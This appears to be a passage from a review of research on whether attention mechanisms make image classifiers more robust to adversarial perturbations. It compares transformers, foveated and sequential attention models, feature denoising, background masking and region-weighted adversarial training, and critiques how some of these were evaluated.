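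$$\lambda \, L_2(X', X) - \mathrm{CE}\big(f(X'), y\big)$$

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label and CE is the cross-entropy loss. A higher λ keeps the attacked image closer to the original.

Changing pixels was the most effective attack on the ResNets, while changing phases was the most effective on ViT and Swin. At perturbation sizes where most attacks succeeded, the transformers resisted pixel changes at least as well as the ResNets but were more vulnerable to changes in phase and magnitude. With very small perturbations, some of the transformers did about as well as the ResNets under the phase and magnitude attacks and better under the pixel attack.

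Any image produced by changing phases could also be produced by changing pixels, because the difference between the attacked image and the original is itself a pixel perturbation of the same size. A perfect pixel attack would therefore be at least as effective as the phase attack. Kim and colleagues' pixel attack did worse on ViT and Swin, so it must have missed some adversarial examples, and at least part of the transformers' apparent robustness to it came from an incomplete search.

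Kim and colleagues suggest why the search is difficult. They moved an image in a straight line towards its attacked version and tracked how the transformer's features changed. When the attack had changed pixels, the features changed direction sharply, so the direction that looked best at the start could soon become a poor one. The features changed direction much less when the attack had changed phases. AutoAttack might search the pixels more thoroughly than their pixel attack did, but these results are a reason to test transformers with more than one kind of search.

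An experiment by Kim and colleagues also fits the idea that transformers depend more on broad structure. They combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another, which roughly preserves the second image's outlines. ViT-B gave the mixed image the second image's class in 33.92% of cases, compared with 2.04% for ResNet-50. Training again mattered as well as architecture. When DeiT-S was trained by distillation from a convolutional network, it behaved more like a ResNet than the other transformers did. Without distillation, it was more vulnerable to changes in phase than to changes in pixels.

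### How an attack can redirect attention

An attacker can change the output of a classifier with attention by changing the features that attention combines or the weights it gives them. In the earlier four-region example, where the object has a score of 2, raising one background score from 0 to 3 cuts the object's weight from 0.71 to 0.25.

Making attention more selective doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the network multiplies all its scores by three. On the clean image, the object's score becomes 6 and its weight rises to 0.99. But the same perturbation now raises the background score to 9 instead of 3, and the object's weight falls to about 0.05. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so multiplying the scores also magnifies the effect of any mistake in their order.

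The more selective version can nevertheless appear safer under a gradient attack. For two different regions i and j, a small increase in the score of region j changes the weight of region i at the rate

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -a_i\,a_j$$

In the original example, this rate is about −0.07 for the object and one background region. Multiplying the scores by three makes the background weight so small that the rate is only about −0.0024. The scores are now three times as sensitive to the pixels, but the attacker's gradient for this route is about nine times weaker at the start. A gradient attack may therefore miss a large change in attention that lies within the budget. Whether the budget allows such a change depends on how sensitive the network's scores are to small changes in pixel values.

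Attacks on S3TA, Zoran and colleagues' sequential attention model, sometimes draw attention away from the main object. Patch attacks on vision transformers may work in a similar way. They change only a small part of the image, but without the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. Self-attention compares every patch's query with the altered patch's key, so one altered patch can affect many tokens in a single block. Kim and colleagues describe two attacks from 2022 that worked against transformers because of this mechanism, though the altered patches are usually visible.

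Self-attention doesn't always make a network more vulnerable to patches. Bai and colleagues tested an attack that covers up to 10% of the image with four textured patches. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, although both had about 77% on clean images. Bai and colleagues suspected the difference came from training, because DeiT-S had learned from strongly altered images. One of the alterations, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels.

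Training the ResNet with CutMix raised its accuracy under the patch attack to 49.1% and its clean accuracy slightly, to 77.2%. Adding RandAug, a set of random image changes, gave 52.4% under attack and 76.7% on clean images. With ten patches instead of four, this ResNet still led DeiT-S, by 34.5% to 28.9%. The transformer's initial advantage of 28 points therefore didn't depend on self-attention.

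### Foveation and token selection

A network that processes only part of an image might be harder to attack, because perturbations elsewhere would have less effect. Human vision is sharp at the centre of gaze and blurred around it, which is called foveation. The idea of using foveation as a defence goes back at least to *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015).

The Foveated Dynamic Transformer adapts the idea to self-attention. Each token receives features at three scales, and each block then selects which tokens to process. Every part of the image gets the same mixture of scales, so the model has no blurred periphery, as Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge. They trained it on clean images from ImageNet-100 and reported its average accuracy over 13 tests, alongside the results for each test. In the table, the last three columns use a budget of 8/255:

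| Network | Tokens processed | Clean | Average of 13 tests | FFGSM, 1 step | BIM, 10 steps | MI-FGSM, 10 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeiT-S | 100% | 80.9% | 26.3% | 21.9% | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| Foveated, target 100% | 100% | 84.5% | 32.5% | 34.7% | 11.8% | 2.5% |
| Foveated, target 50% | 56% | 81.9% | 33.3% | 24.9% | 17.9% | 3.1% |
| Foveated, target 30% | 37% | 80.0% | 40.1% | 27.6% | 30.8% | 8.9% |
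| Foveated, target 20% | 29% | 75.4% | 45.9% | 32.0% | 41.5% | 16.6% |

FFGSM is FGSM started from a random point within the budget. BIM is essentially PGD without a random start. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also depends on the gradients from earlier steps.

The averages suggest that stricter selection makes the network much more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean images. With a target of 20%, its clean accuracy was 9.1 points lower than with all tokens, and its average accuracy across the 13 tests was 13.4 points higher. That average is not a robust accuracy, because it mixes attacks with different budgets, several of which take five steps or fewer, and includes a test with ordinary random noise, under which the network with a 20% target kept 69.7% accuracy. MI-FGSM was the most successful attack at 8/255, so the network's robust accuracy at that budget is at most 16.6% with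 the 20% target and at most 2.5% with all tokens.

Even these upper bounds may be far too high for the networks that select few tokens. DeiT-S and the foveated networks with targets of 50% and 100% were less accurate under ten steps of BIM than under one step of FFGSM, as expected. The order reversed at the stricter targets of 30% and 20%. With the 20% target, the network kept 41.5% accuracy under the ten-step attack and 32.0% under the one-step attack. A one-step attack that does better than a many-step one is a symptom of gradient masking.

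The network's yes-or-no choice of tokens is a reason to expect gradient masking. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves that choice the same, so the choice contributes nothing to the gradient, although a slightly larger change could reverse it. Akkaya and colleagues used the approximate gradient from Gumbel-softmax only in training, and attacked the network exactly as it runs at test time. The attacker therefore had a gradient for changing the features of the selected tokens, but none for changing the selection.

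This may also affect where the perturbations appear. In Akkaya and colleagues' example images, perturbations against the foveated network were concentrated on relevant parts of the picture, while those against DeiT were more spread out. That could mean the network successfully ignores the background, or that the attack had no gradient it could use to bring background tokens back into the selection.

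k-Winners-Take-All also makes abrupt choices about what to keep, and Tramèr and colleagues broke it by averaging gradients over randomly perturbed copies of each image. The success of MI-FGSM suggests that the foveated network may have a similar weakness, because momentum also averages gradients, though only over successive steps. An adaptive attack could combine such averaging with the approximate gradient from training to target both the selection and the features.

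Selecting fewer tokens also didn't make the network more robust in general. On images with common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, its average accuracy was 62.9% when it processed every token and 48.2% with a target of 20%, compared with 56.0% for DeiT-S. These corruptions don't exploit the network's gradients, so accuracy should have fallen less if strict selection mainly removed irrelevant parts of the picture.

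## Does directing a classifier to the object make robustness cheaper in clean accuracy?

Two comparisons can show whether attention reduces the clean accuracy lost in making a classifier robust. One is to train a network with attention and a network without it, each both ordinarily and adversarially, and check which loses less clean accuracy under adversarial training. The other is to take adversarially trained networks with similar robust accuracy and check which labels more clean images correctly. For the first comparison, higher clean accuracy after adversarial training isn't enough, because if attention adds two points under both kinds of training, the loss is unchanged.

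### Scoring each position against the whole image

Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, added attention to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their design follows Jetley and colleagues', in which the final layer classifies h, a weighted average of the local features ℓₙ, instead of the whole-image vector g. The difference lies in how the network scores each position:

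$$c_n = f(\ell_n, g)$$

Here f is a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Because f is nonlinear, g can affect the weights, which it couldn't in one of Jetley and colleagues' formulas.

Liu and JaJa also added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert_2$$

where x′ is the attacked version of the image x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training alone only requires the network to give x′ the right label. The penalty also requires the features of x and x′ to be close together.

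They trained four versions of a narrow residual network with five-step PGD at 8/255. The last column of the table uses a different attack, which works on the margin between the correct label's score and the highest other score:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 200 steps | Margin attack, 100 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training alone | 80.79% | 38.64% | 39.98% |
| with attention | 82.43% | 40.72% | 40.31% |
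| with the penalty | 79.52% | 43.70% | 42.87% |
| with both | 81.20% | 44.54% | 44.26% |

Most of the robustness came from the penalty, which raised accuracy under PGD by 5.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3. Attention raised clean accuracy by about 1.6 points with or without the penalty, more than offsetting that loss. Its effect on robustness was smaller and depended on the attack, at 2.1 points under PGD and 0.3 under the margin attack.

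The results were similar for a network three times as wide. On CIFAR-100, however, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points, and attention recovered only 1.1 of them. The network with both the penalty and attention had 50.66% clean accuracy and 23.62% accuracy under 200-step PGD, compared with 52.70% and 19.41% for adversarial training alone.

Attention may not have caused the whole gain in clean accuracy. To compute g, Liu and JaJa replaced the network's average pooling with a convolutional layer between two max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small area. They didn't test the new layers without attention.

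Their results also don't show that attention reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. In separate experiments with ordinary training, the narrow network reached 92.87% clean accuracy with attention and 88.79% in what seems to be its plain form. If so, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points with attention and 8.0 points without it. This comparison is rough because the two ordinarily trained networks may have had different training settings.

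The attention maps look sensible, concentrating on animals' heads and legs and on the wings of aeroplanes. Liu and JaJa also ranked features by how far an attack moved them and found that the steadier ones had higher weights. They concluded that attention favours robust features. But the higher weights could also be what made those features steadier, since adversarial training works best when it protects the features that most affect the label.

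### Keeping the attention map steady

Liu and JaJa's penalty compares features after attention has combined them. An attention-consistency penalty compares the maps themselves. In a simple form, the training loss would be

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda \sum_i \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)^2$$

where aᵢ is the attention weight at position i. The reason for such a penalty is easy to see in an example from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026). After an attack on a vision transformer, nearly all the attention in its last layer collapsed onto a single patch.

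But a steady attention map doesn't make a classifier robust, because an attacker who can't move the attention can still change the features at the positions that receive it. Plain average pooling gives every position the same weight in every image, so a penalty on changes in the map would always be zero. Ordinary ResNets use average pooling, and their robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets is about zero.

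Researchers have also developed consistency penalties for attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a decision. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes several, but they are meant to keep explanations stable under geometric transformations or changes in the data, so they provide little evidence about adversarial attacks. For adversarial training, Wang and colleagues note in *Robust Alignment* that consistency penalties usually lower clean accuracy further. Liu and JaJa's results on both CIFAR datasets fit this pattern.

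Penalties of this kind also need to be tested against strong attacks. Adversarial logit pairing encourages a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked copy. It initially looked effective, but Zoran and colleagues note that it does poorly under stronger attacks. Liu and JaJa's penalty did better than logit pairing under the margin attack (42.87% compared with 39.15%), but their paper predates AutoAttack.

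### Looking at the image several times

Zoran and colleagues tested attention on ImageNet with S3TA, their sequential model. It works in rounds:

1. A ResNet-152 processes the image once and produces a grid of 28 by 28 positions. At each position, 32 channels serve as the key and 2,016 as the value. The model attaches a fixed code for the position to both.
2. A recurrent controller turns its current state into four queries.
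3. Each query produces an attention map over all 784 positions.
4. Each map's weighted sum of the values becomes an answer to its query.
5. The controller updates its state with the four answers and issues new queries. After the last round, a small network turns its state into a label.

The position code preserves each feature's location, which summing over the grid would otherwise discard. The first queries are the same for every image because the controller has not yet received any information from it. Later queries depend on the earlier answers. Extra rounds add computation but no parameters.

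Zoran and colleagues trained S3TA and a plain ResNet-152 adversarially at 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. They used targeted attacks with randomly chosen targets, both in training and in the main tests. The table also includes a feature-denoising network, a rival design that uses a form of self-attention:

| Network | PGD steps in training | Clean | Attack, 100 steps | Attack, 1,000 steps |
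|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.66% | 36.91% | 29.50% |
| S3TA, 2 rounds | 10 | 72.30% | 40.13% | 33.97% |
| S3TA, 4 rounds | 10 | 72.48% | 42.54% | 37.99% |
| S3TA, 16 rounds | 10 | 72.54% | 44.19% | 38.70% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.62% | 39.56% | 36.18% |
| Feature denoising | 30 | 66.02% | 45.84% | 43.39% |
| S3TA, 16 rounds | 30 | 64.55% | 47.18% | 46.11% |

With ten-step training, 16 rounds of attention raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points and accuracy under the longest attack by 9.2. Two rounds produced most of the clean gain and about half of the robust gain. Going from 4 rounds to 16 added less than a point to either accuracy.

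The best evidence that attention reduces the clean accuracy lost in gaining robustness comes from comparing two models with different training. S3TA with ten-step training was slightly more robust to this attack than the ResNet with thirty-step training, at 38.70% compared with 36.18%, and its clean accuracy was 8.9 points higher.

Beyond that level, though, S3TA lost about as much clean accuracy as the ResNet for each point of robust accuracy gained. Moving from ten-step to thirty-step training lowered S3TA's clean accuracy by 8.0 points and raised its robust accuracy by 7.4. The ResNet lost 7.0 points and gained 6.7. S3TA had started with a better combination of clean and robust accuracy.

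It's unclear how much of the better start came from attention. Zoran and colleagues removed most of the steps that shrink a ResNet's grid to 7 by 7, which gave S3TA sixteen times as many final positions and roughly quadrupled the computation in the convolutional layers. They don't report results for a ResNet with the finer grid and plain average pooling, so the finer grid could explain some or all of the difference between the ResNet and S3TA with two rounds. It can't explain the further gain from 2 rounds to 16, because those models share the same grid, but the additional recurrent computation could.

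Targeted attacks also overstate the robustness of all these networks. Under untargeted PGD with 200 steps at the same 16/255, S3TA had 9.8% accuracy and ResNet-152 had 6.3%. At the usual 4/255, they had 46.75% and 39.7%. A training method that makes the loss nearly linear around each image reached 47.0% at 4/255, so a change in training matched S3TA's robustness there.

Zoran and colleagues also tried a stronger targeted attack, a 250-step version of PGD that uses Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of its steps. It reduced the thirty-step S3TA's accuracy to 36.83%, nearly ten points below its accuracy under ordinary 250-step PGD. Feature denoising fell to 32.99% and ResNet-152 to 26.38%, so the ranking of the three models stayed the same.

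Several checks suggest that S3TA doesn't rely on gradient masking. A gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD, and allowing 100 random starting points lowered the thirty-step model's accuracy by only about one point. But Zoran and colleagues note that PGD may not be the best attack on a sequential model, and their tests predate AutoAttack. An attack designed around the controller's queries might reduce S3TA's lead.

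Their examples also show that training doesn't keep attention on the object. In one, the attacker tried to make the model label the image "bloodhound". Some of the model's attention maps stayed on the main object, while others moved to a group of branches that the attack had made look slightly like a dog.

### Averaging similar positions

The feature-denoising network in the table comes from Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They noticed that a perturbation too small to see can cause strong responses all over a network's feature grids, including in parts of the image that are irrelevant to the label. Their remedy was a block that averages each position's features with those of similar positions anywhere in the image:

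$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j$$

The block computes the weights aᵢⱼ from queries and keys, as in self-attention, but it averages the features x themselves rather than separately computed value vectors, as a transformer would. A 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels of y at each position, and the block adds the result to the original features.

Xie and colleagues put four such blocks into a ResNet-152. They trained it both ordinarily and adversarially, which allows a direct comparison of the cost:

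| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-152 | 78.91% | 62.32% | 16.59 points |
| with four denoising blocks | 79.08% | 65.30% | 13.78 points |

The blocks reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training by 2.8 points. Under ordinary training, they added only 0.17 points, compared with 0.13 for four standard residual blocks. They also raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.6% under a targeted 2,000-step attack at 16/255. Unlike Liu and JaJa's attention, these blocks helped clean accuracy mainly when the network was trained adversarially.

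Extra parameters don't fully explain the robustness. Xie and colleagues built a "null" block that kept the 1×1 convolution but did no averaging, and it gave less robustness under PGD than every kind of denoising they tried. They don't report the null block's clean accuracy after adversarial training, so the added layers may still account for part of the rise in clean accuracy from 62.32% to 65.30%.

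The benefit probably did not come from finding the object, either. The blocks average similar positions in the background as well as on the object, and even an equal-weight average over 3 by 3 positions improved robustness to PGD. The choice of positions mattered more against five attacks that didn't have access to the network. The ResNet-152 kept 43.1% accuracy under these attacks, the null block raised this to 44.1%, and small local filters gave between 43.6% and 44.4%. Averaging over the whole image with attention weights gave 46.4%.

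Averaging can't defend a network on its own, because it cancels most random noise but may not cancel an attacker's changes. Adversarial training has to teach the rest of the network how to use the averaged features. When Xie and colleagues removed the 1×1 convolution from the blocks, accuracy under a 100-step attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. Zoran and colleagues measured 39.56% for a plain ResNet-152 after similar training.

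Zoran and colleagues' table shows that, after thirty-step training, denoising had 1.5 points more clean accuracy than S3TA, while S3TA had 2.7 points more robust accuracy under the longest attack. Without accuracy–robustness curves for both, we can't tell which would have higher clean accuracy at a given level of robustness.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with a similarly structured block, which replaces the attention weights with the same fixed blur for every image. The block is meant to make explanations of the network's decisions more stable, so the paper tests a different benefit of smoothing.

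### Taking the background away

Attention modules have to learn where the object is. In *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) supplied the object's region instead. Earlier work had found that turning every pixel of an MNIST digit fully black or white makes a classifier much more robust. Vaishnavi and colleagues suspected that this worked by removing perturbations from the background, and tested the idea on other images by setting all background pixels to black.

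They used two collections. One contained small images of ten kinds of object, such as chairs, boats and sheep, cropped from the COCO photograph collection, with masks that came with the photographs. The other contained 43 kinds of German road sign, with masks from a simple segmentation program. They trained a VGG-19 network on each version and attacked it with ten-step PGD at 8/255:

| Images | Background | Training | Clean | Robust |
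|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| COCO objects | kept | ordinary | 79.46% | 2.28% |
| COCO objects | removed | ordinary | 81.64% | 3.01% |
| COCO objects | kept | adversarial | 61.51% | 30.80% |
| COCO objects | removed | adversarial | 72.92% | 53.62% |
| Road signs | kept | ordinary | 98.04% | 18.69% |
| Road signs | removed | ordinary | 98.04% | 38.38% |
| Road signs | kept | adversarial | 89.54% | 55.25% |
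| Road signs | removed | adversarial | 91.20% | 64.57% |

On the COCO objects, removing the background reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training from 18.0 to 8.7 points and raised robust accuracy by 22.8 points. On road signs, the drop in clean accuracy shrank from 8.5 to 6.8 points.

These numbers are so good partly because the test was easier. The attacker could change only foreground pixels, which made up about 56% of each COCO image and 25% of each road-sign image. The masks also came from the clean image, so no attack could corrupt them. Vaishnavi and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on what foreground masks could achieve. A real system would need a segmentation network to find the object, and attackers can fool those too.

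The mask may also help by leaving a sharp outline against black, which can be a strong clue to what an object is, as with an umbrella. Since the attacker can't change the black pixels, this clue largely survives the attack. It may also explain why masking slightly raised clean accuracy on COCO with ordinary training, even though Xiao and colleagues' background swaps suggest that backgrounds normally help. Giving the network the outline while keeping the background would help separate the effect of the outline from that of ignoring the background.

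Without adversarial training, the masked COCO network kept only 3.01% accuracy. An attacker confined to the object could still change nearly every label.

Glimpse models also remove much of the background by cropping. In *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) tested two of them, GFNet and FALcon, without adversarial training. GFNet first classifies a shrunken copy of the image, then chooses a few small crops to examine. FALcon expands a box from several starting points until the box contains an object, then classifies the contents.

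Against PGD examples built on a separate ResNet-34 at 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept about 31% accuracy, FALcon about 50% and GFNet about 58%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 47.63%, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 47.91%. GFNet was more accurate than the adversarially trained network on both clean images and these examples, but this doesn't show that it is more robust. The figures are loose upper bounds on robust accuracy because the attacker never used the glimpse models' gradients or targeted their choice of crops. Perturbations built for a full-size image may also lose some of their effect when a model crops and resizes it.

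*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) more directly tested a related method, R-Blur, which trains a network on images blurred to imitate peripheral vision. The evaluation used an attack with access to the network, varied the number of steps and how the attack computed gradients, and found no sign of gradient masking.

### Perturbing only part of each training image

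A defender can also direct a classifier to the object by choosing which parts of the training images to perturb, without changing the network or the test images. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) perturbed only the background. They expected the network to learn to rely less on the background while still using the object's useful details, including fragile ones.

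They first showed that backgrounds can be a weakness by attacking only the pixels outside a box around the object in nine photographs. The average probability that an Inception v3 network gave to the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002.

For training, they used a cheaper rule that left the middle of each image alone and perturbed the rest. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers, and the budget was 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255. They report the average loss instead of accuracy. For ten classes, giving every label the same probability produces a loss of 2.30, and a much higher loss means the network is confidently wrong. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

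| Training | Loss on clean images | Loss, whole image attacked | Loss, background attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.2144 | 54.00 | 2.96 |
| Adversarial, whole image | 0.4049 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| Adversarial, background only | 0.2109 | 45.37 | 0.23 |

Training on background perturbations protected the network against background attacks. Its loss on clean images was 1.6% lower than the ordinary network's, a difference too small to mean much without repeated runs. The network still misclassified images with high confidence under an attack on the whole image, so it gained almost no general robustness.

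On MNIST, the same method reduced the loss under a whole-image attack from 68.19 to 0.55, close to the 0.27 reached with standard adversarial training. MNIST's handwritten digits are an easier case because their backgrounds are plain black and a network needs few fragile details to recognise them.

In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took nearly the opposite approach. Their method, PART, keeps the full training budget of 8/255 on the regions that matter most to the label and lowers it to 7/255 elsewhere. It identifies those regions after 20 epochs of standard adversarial training, using a class activation map, which estimates how much each region contributes to a label.

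They tested all networks with AutoAttack at the full 8/255 on every pixel and averaged three training runs:

| Images | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | standard adversarial | 82.58% | 41.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | with PART | 83.42% | 41.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 78.16% | 45.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with PART | 79.36% | 45.97% |
| SVHN | standard adversarial | 91.06% | 45.48% |
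| SVHN | with PART | 93.14% | 45.67% |
| TinyImageNet | standard adversarial | 43.51% | 10.53% |
| TinyImageNet | with PART | 44.87% | 10.76% |

In each of these cases, PART raised clean accuracy by 0.8 to 2.1 points and lost no robust accuracy. The gains are modest, but the tests are much stronger than those for S3TA or foreground masks. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that used PART's map to choose where to perturb most, and PART still did at least as well as standard training.

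However, lowering the training budget in any part of the image tends to raise clean accuracy. The main results compare PART only with training at the full budget, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right pixels. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained with a budget of 6/255 in one quarter of the image and 12/255 in the other three. Moving the low-budget quarter from the bottom right to the top left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.75% to 47.69%. Where the budget is lowered therefore seems to matter, but a corner of the image doesn't represent its background well.

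*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) gives a further reason to doubt that PART works by focusing on the object, because it reports a similar benefit from treating the important pixels in the opposite way. Its method, SIP-AT, leaves those pixels unperturbed in training and attacks only the rest, much as Rothberg and colleagues did. It finds the important pixels from human annotations or from the gradients of an adversarially trained network. Leaving them unperturbed is meant to let the classifier keep fragile but predictive features on the object, of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues described.

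Redgrave and Czajka tested SIP-AT with AutoAttack at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They report higher clean accuracy and equal or better robust accuracy, with the largest improvements at the smallest budgets. Weaker training perturbations would tend to produce this pattern.

PART and SIP-AT differ in which pixels they treat as needing protection, but both perturb training images less than standard adversarial training does. The smaller total perturbation is the simplest explanation for why both improve clean accuracy. A direct test would lower the perturbation budget by the same total amount on randomly chosen pixels. If clean and robust accuracy matched those of PART and SIP-AT, the maps of important regions would be unnecessary.

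## What does adversarial training do to a vision transformer's attention?

The methods in the previous section gave a classifier an attention module or a map of the object. A vision transformer already computes attention in every block, and adversarial training changes the model weights that produce it. Training could concentrate attention on the object, or make it more uniform because an attacker can exploit attention weights that depend on the image. A theory from 2026 predicts both outcomes, at different perturbation sizes.

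### One signal patch among noise patches

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues analysed a transformer simple enough to prove results about. Their artificial data have two equally common classes, and each image consists of M patches, which are vectors of d numbers. One patch, the signal, is the vector μ₊ in every image of one class and μ₋ in every image of the other. The two vectors have the same length, ‖μ‖, and are at right angles to each other. The remaining patches contain random noise unrelated to the class.

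The network has one attention layer, followed by a layer with fixed weights. Its score for an image is

$$f(X) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_{li}\,(x_i \cdot v)$$

where a_{li} is the weight that patch l gives to patch i, and v combines the value matrix with the fixed output weights. The sign of the score determines the label. Training adjusts the query, key and value matrices. The network has no position codes, so it has to recognise the signal patch by its content.

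The attacker can move each patch by an ℓ₂ distance of up to τ. The results depend on how τ compares with the signal strength ‖μ‖ and on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the length of the signal patch divided by the typical length of a noise patch.

### Three sizes of perturbation

With small perturbations, attention learns to pick the signal patch through a feedback loop. Early in training, v begins to line up with the signal, so giving the signal patch more weight lowers the loss. The larger weight then makes v learn more from the signal. Zhang and colleagues prove that this loop still occurs under adversarial training if τ is at most of the order of ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Within that limit, the attacker can change an attention weight by a factor of at most e/2, or about 1.36, so a weight of 0.80 on the signal patch can't fall below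 about 0.59.

With moderate perturbations, the attacker cancels the difference between signal and noise in the updates to the queries and keys. The attention weights then stay close to their starting value of 1/M throughout training. When the weights do not depend on the image, the score is a weighted sum of the input numbers, so the transformer is a linear classifier.

When τ reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%. Even a smaller budget of 0.71‖μ‖, the distance from μ₊ and μ₋ to their midpoint, lets an attacker turn both signals into the same vector, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. The moderate regime must therefore end below 0.71‖μ‖, but the theorem doesn't determine exactly where, because it gives the limits only up to unspecified constants.

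### What uniform attention costs with 16 patches

The guarantees for the small and moderate regimes have the same form:

$$\text{clean error} \le e^{-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}, \qquad \text{robust error} \le e^{-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\tau/\lVert\mu\rVert\right)^2}$$

Here C is an unspecified positive constant. Neither bound contains the attention weights, so the theory doesn't predict that a transformer loses clean accuracy simply because its attention has become uniform. The cost appears in what the network needs to reach these bounds. For N training images, 16 patches and a target training loss of κ, the conditions compare as follows:

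| | Small perturbations | Moderate perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on the signal patch | approaches 1 | stays near 1/16 |
| Required size of N × SNR² | at least a constant | at least of the order of 1/κ |
| Training steps | T | about 16T |

With a target loss of 0.01, N × SNR² must be about 100 times as large, which requires 100 times as many training images at the same SNR or ten times the SNR with the same number of images. These ratios ignore the unspecified constants, so they describe how the requirements scale but can't predict the numbers for a real network. Zhang and colleagues also prove only that the conditions are sufficient, so training might succeed without them.

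Uniform attention has a cost in robustness too, which the theory hides by treating the number of patches as a constant. With uniform weights, the signal contributes only a sixteenth of its strength to the score, while the attacker can push all 16 patches in the harmful direction. Even with the best possible v, the classifier withstands the attack only if

$$\tau < \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{M\sqrt{2}}$$

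For 16 patches, the limit is 4.4% of the signal strength. It would be 71% if all the attention weight were on the signal patch and the attacker couldn't shift it. Selecting the right patch can make a classifier much more robust when most patches are irrelevant, but adversarial training with moderate perturbations prevents this network from learning to select it.

### How far the theory reaches

The signal patch in this artificial data always indicates the correct class, whereas real objects vary, cover several patches and appear against backgrounds that help identify them. The network is also much simpler than a real transformer, with only one attention layer and no shortcut connections.

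The proofs also require extremely long vectors. With 22 training images and a target loss of 0.01, the vector length d_h would have to be at least about 4.8 million, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhang and colleagues used a d_h of 128 in their experiment with 22 images. Their experiments therefore test whether the predicted patterns also appear well outside the theorem's conditions.

On artificial data with 16 patches, clean and robust accuracy both rose from low to high roughly where N × SNR² passed a constant value. The attacker's budget was 5% of the signal strength, slightly above the 4.4% that uniform attention could withstand, so the high robust accuracy suggests that attention favoured the signal patch.

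The paper's appendix tracks attention directly, but with only two patches. At a budget of 2% of the signal strength, attention concentrated on the signal patch. At 10% it stayed nearly uniform, and the training loss still fell to about zero, though more slowly. At 50% the loss didn't fall. Zhang and colleagues link this failure to their 25% limit, but that limit applies only at 100% and above. Uniform attention is a likelier explanation, because with two patches it can withstand at most 35%.

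In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues also report tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, using AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size. More training images and a higher SNR again improved both clean and robust accuracy. But they set the SNR by adding noise to every pixel, so these images had no separate signal and noise patches. The tests support the predictions about noise and the number of training images, but they don't show whether attention concentrates on the object.

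In a last set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues used ViT-Base, a full-sized pre-trained transformer, and found the same effect of data and noise. They froze everything except the query, key and value matrices of the final attention layer. The earlier layers kept the attention they had learned on clean images, so the experiments can't show what adversarial training would have done to attention in those layers.

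### Attention maps in trained networks

Adversarial training at the usual ImageNet budget doesn't seem to make a vision transformer's attention uniform. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) compared an ordinary DeiT-S with one that Bai and colleagues had adversarially trained at 4/255. They looked at the class token's attention maps in the last block, where six "heads" work in parallel and each computes one map.

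In the ordinary network, most attention maps concentrated on a few scattered patches, and the six heads had similar maps. In the robust network, attention covered the object, and different heads focused on different parts of it. Croce and Hein note that these maps resemble those of DINO, a transformer trained without labels.

They found a similar change in XCiT. Because its attention works across channels, they plotted the lengths of the key vectors instead. The ordinary XCiT had strongly activated patches on meaningful parts of the image and also at random positions, while the robust one didn't have the random ones.

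This evidence is visual and comes from a handful of images. It also doesn't show that better attention maps improve accuracy. The robust DeiT-S was about ten points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one, even though its maps matched the object better.

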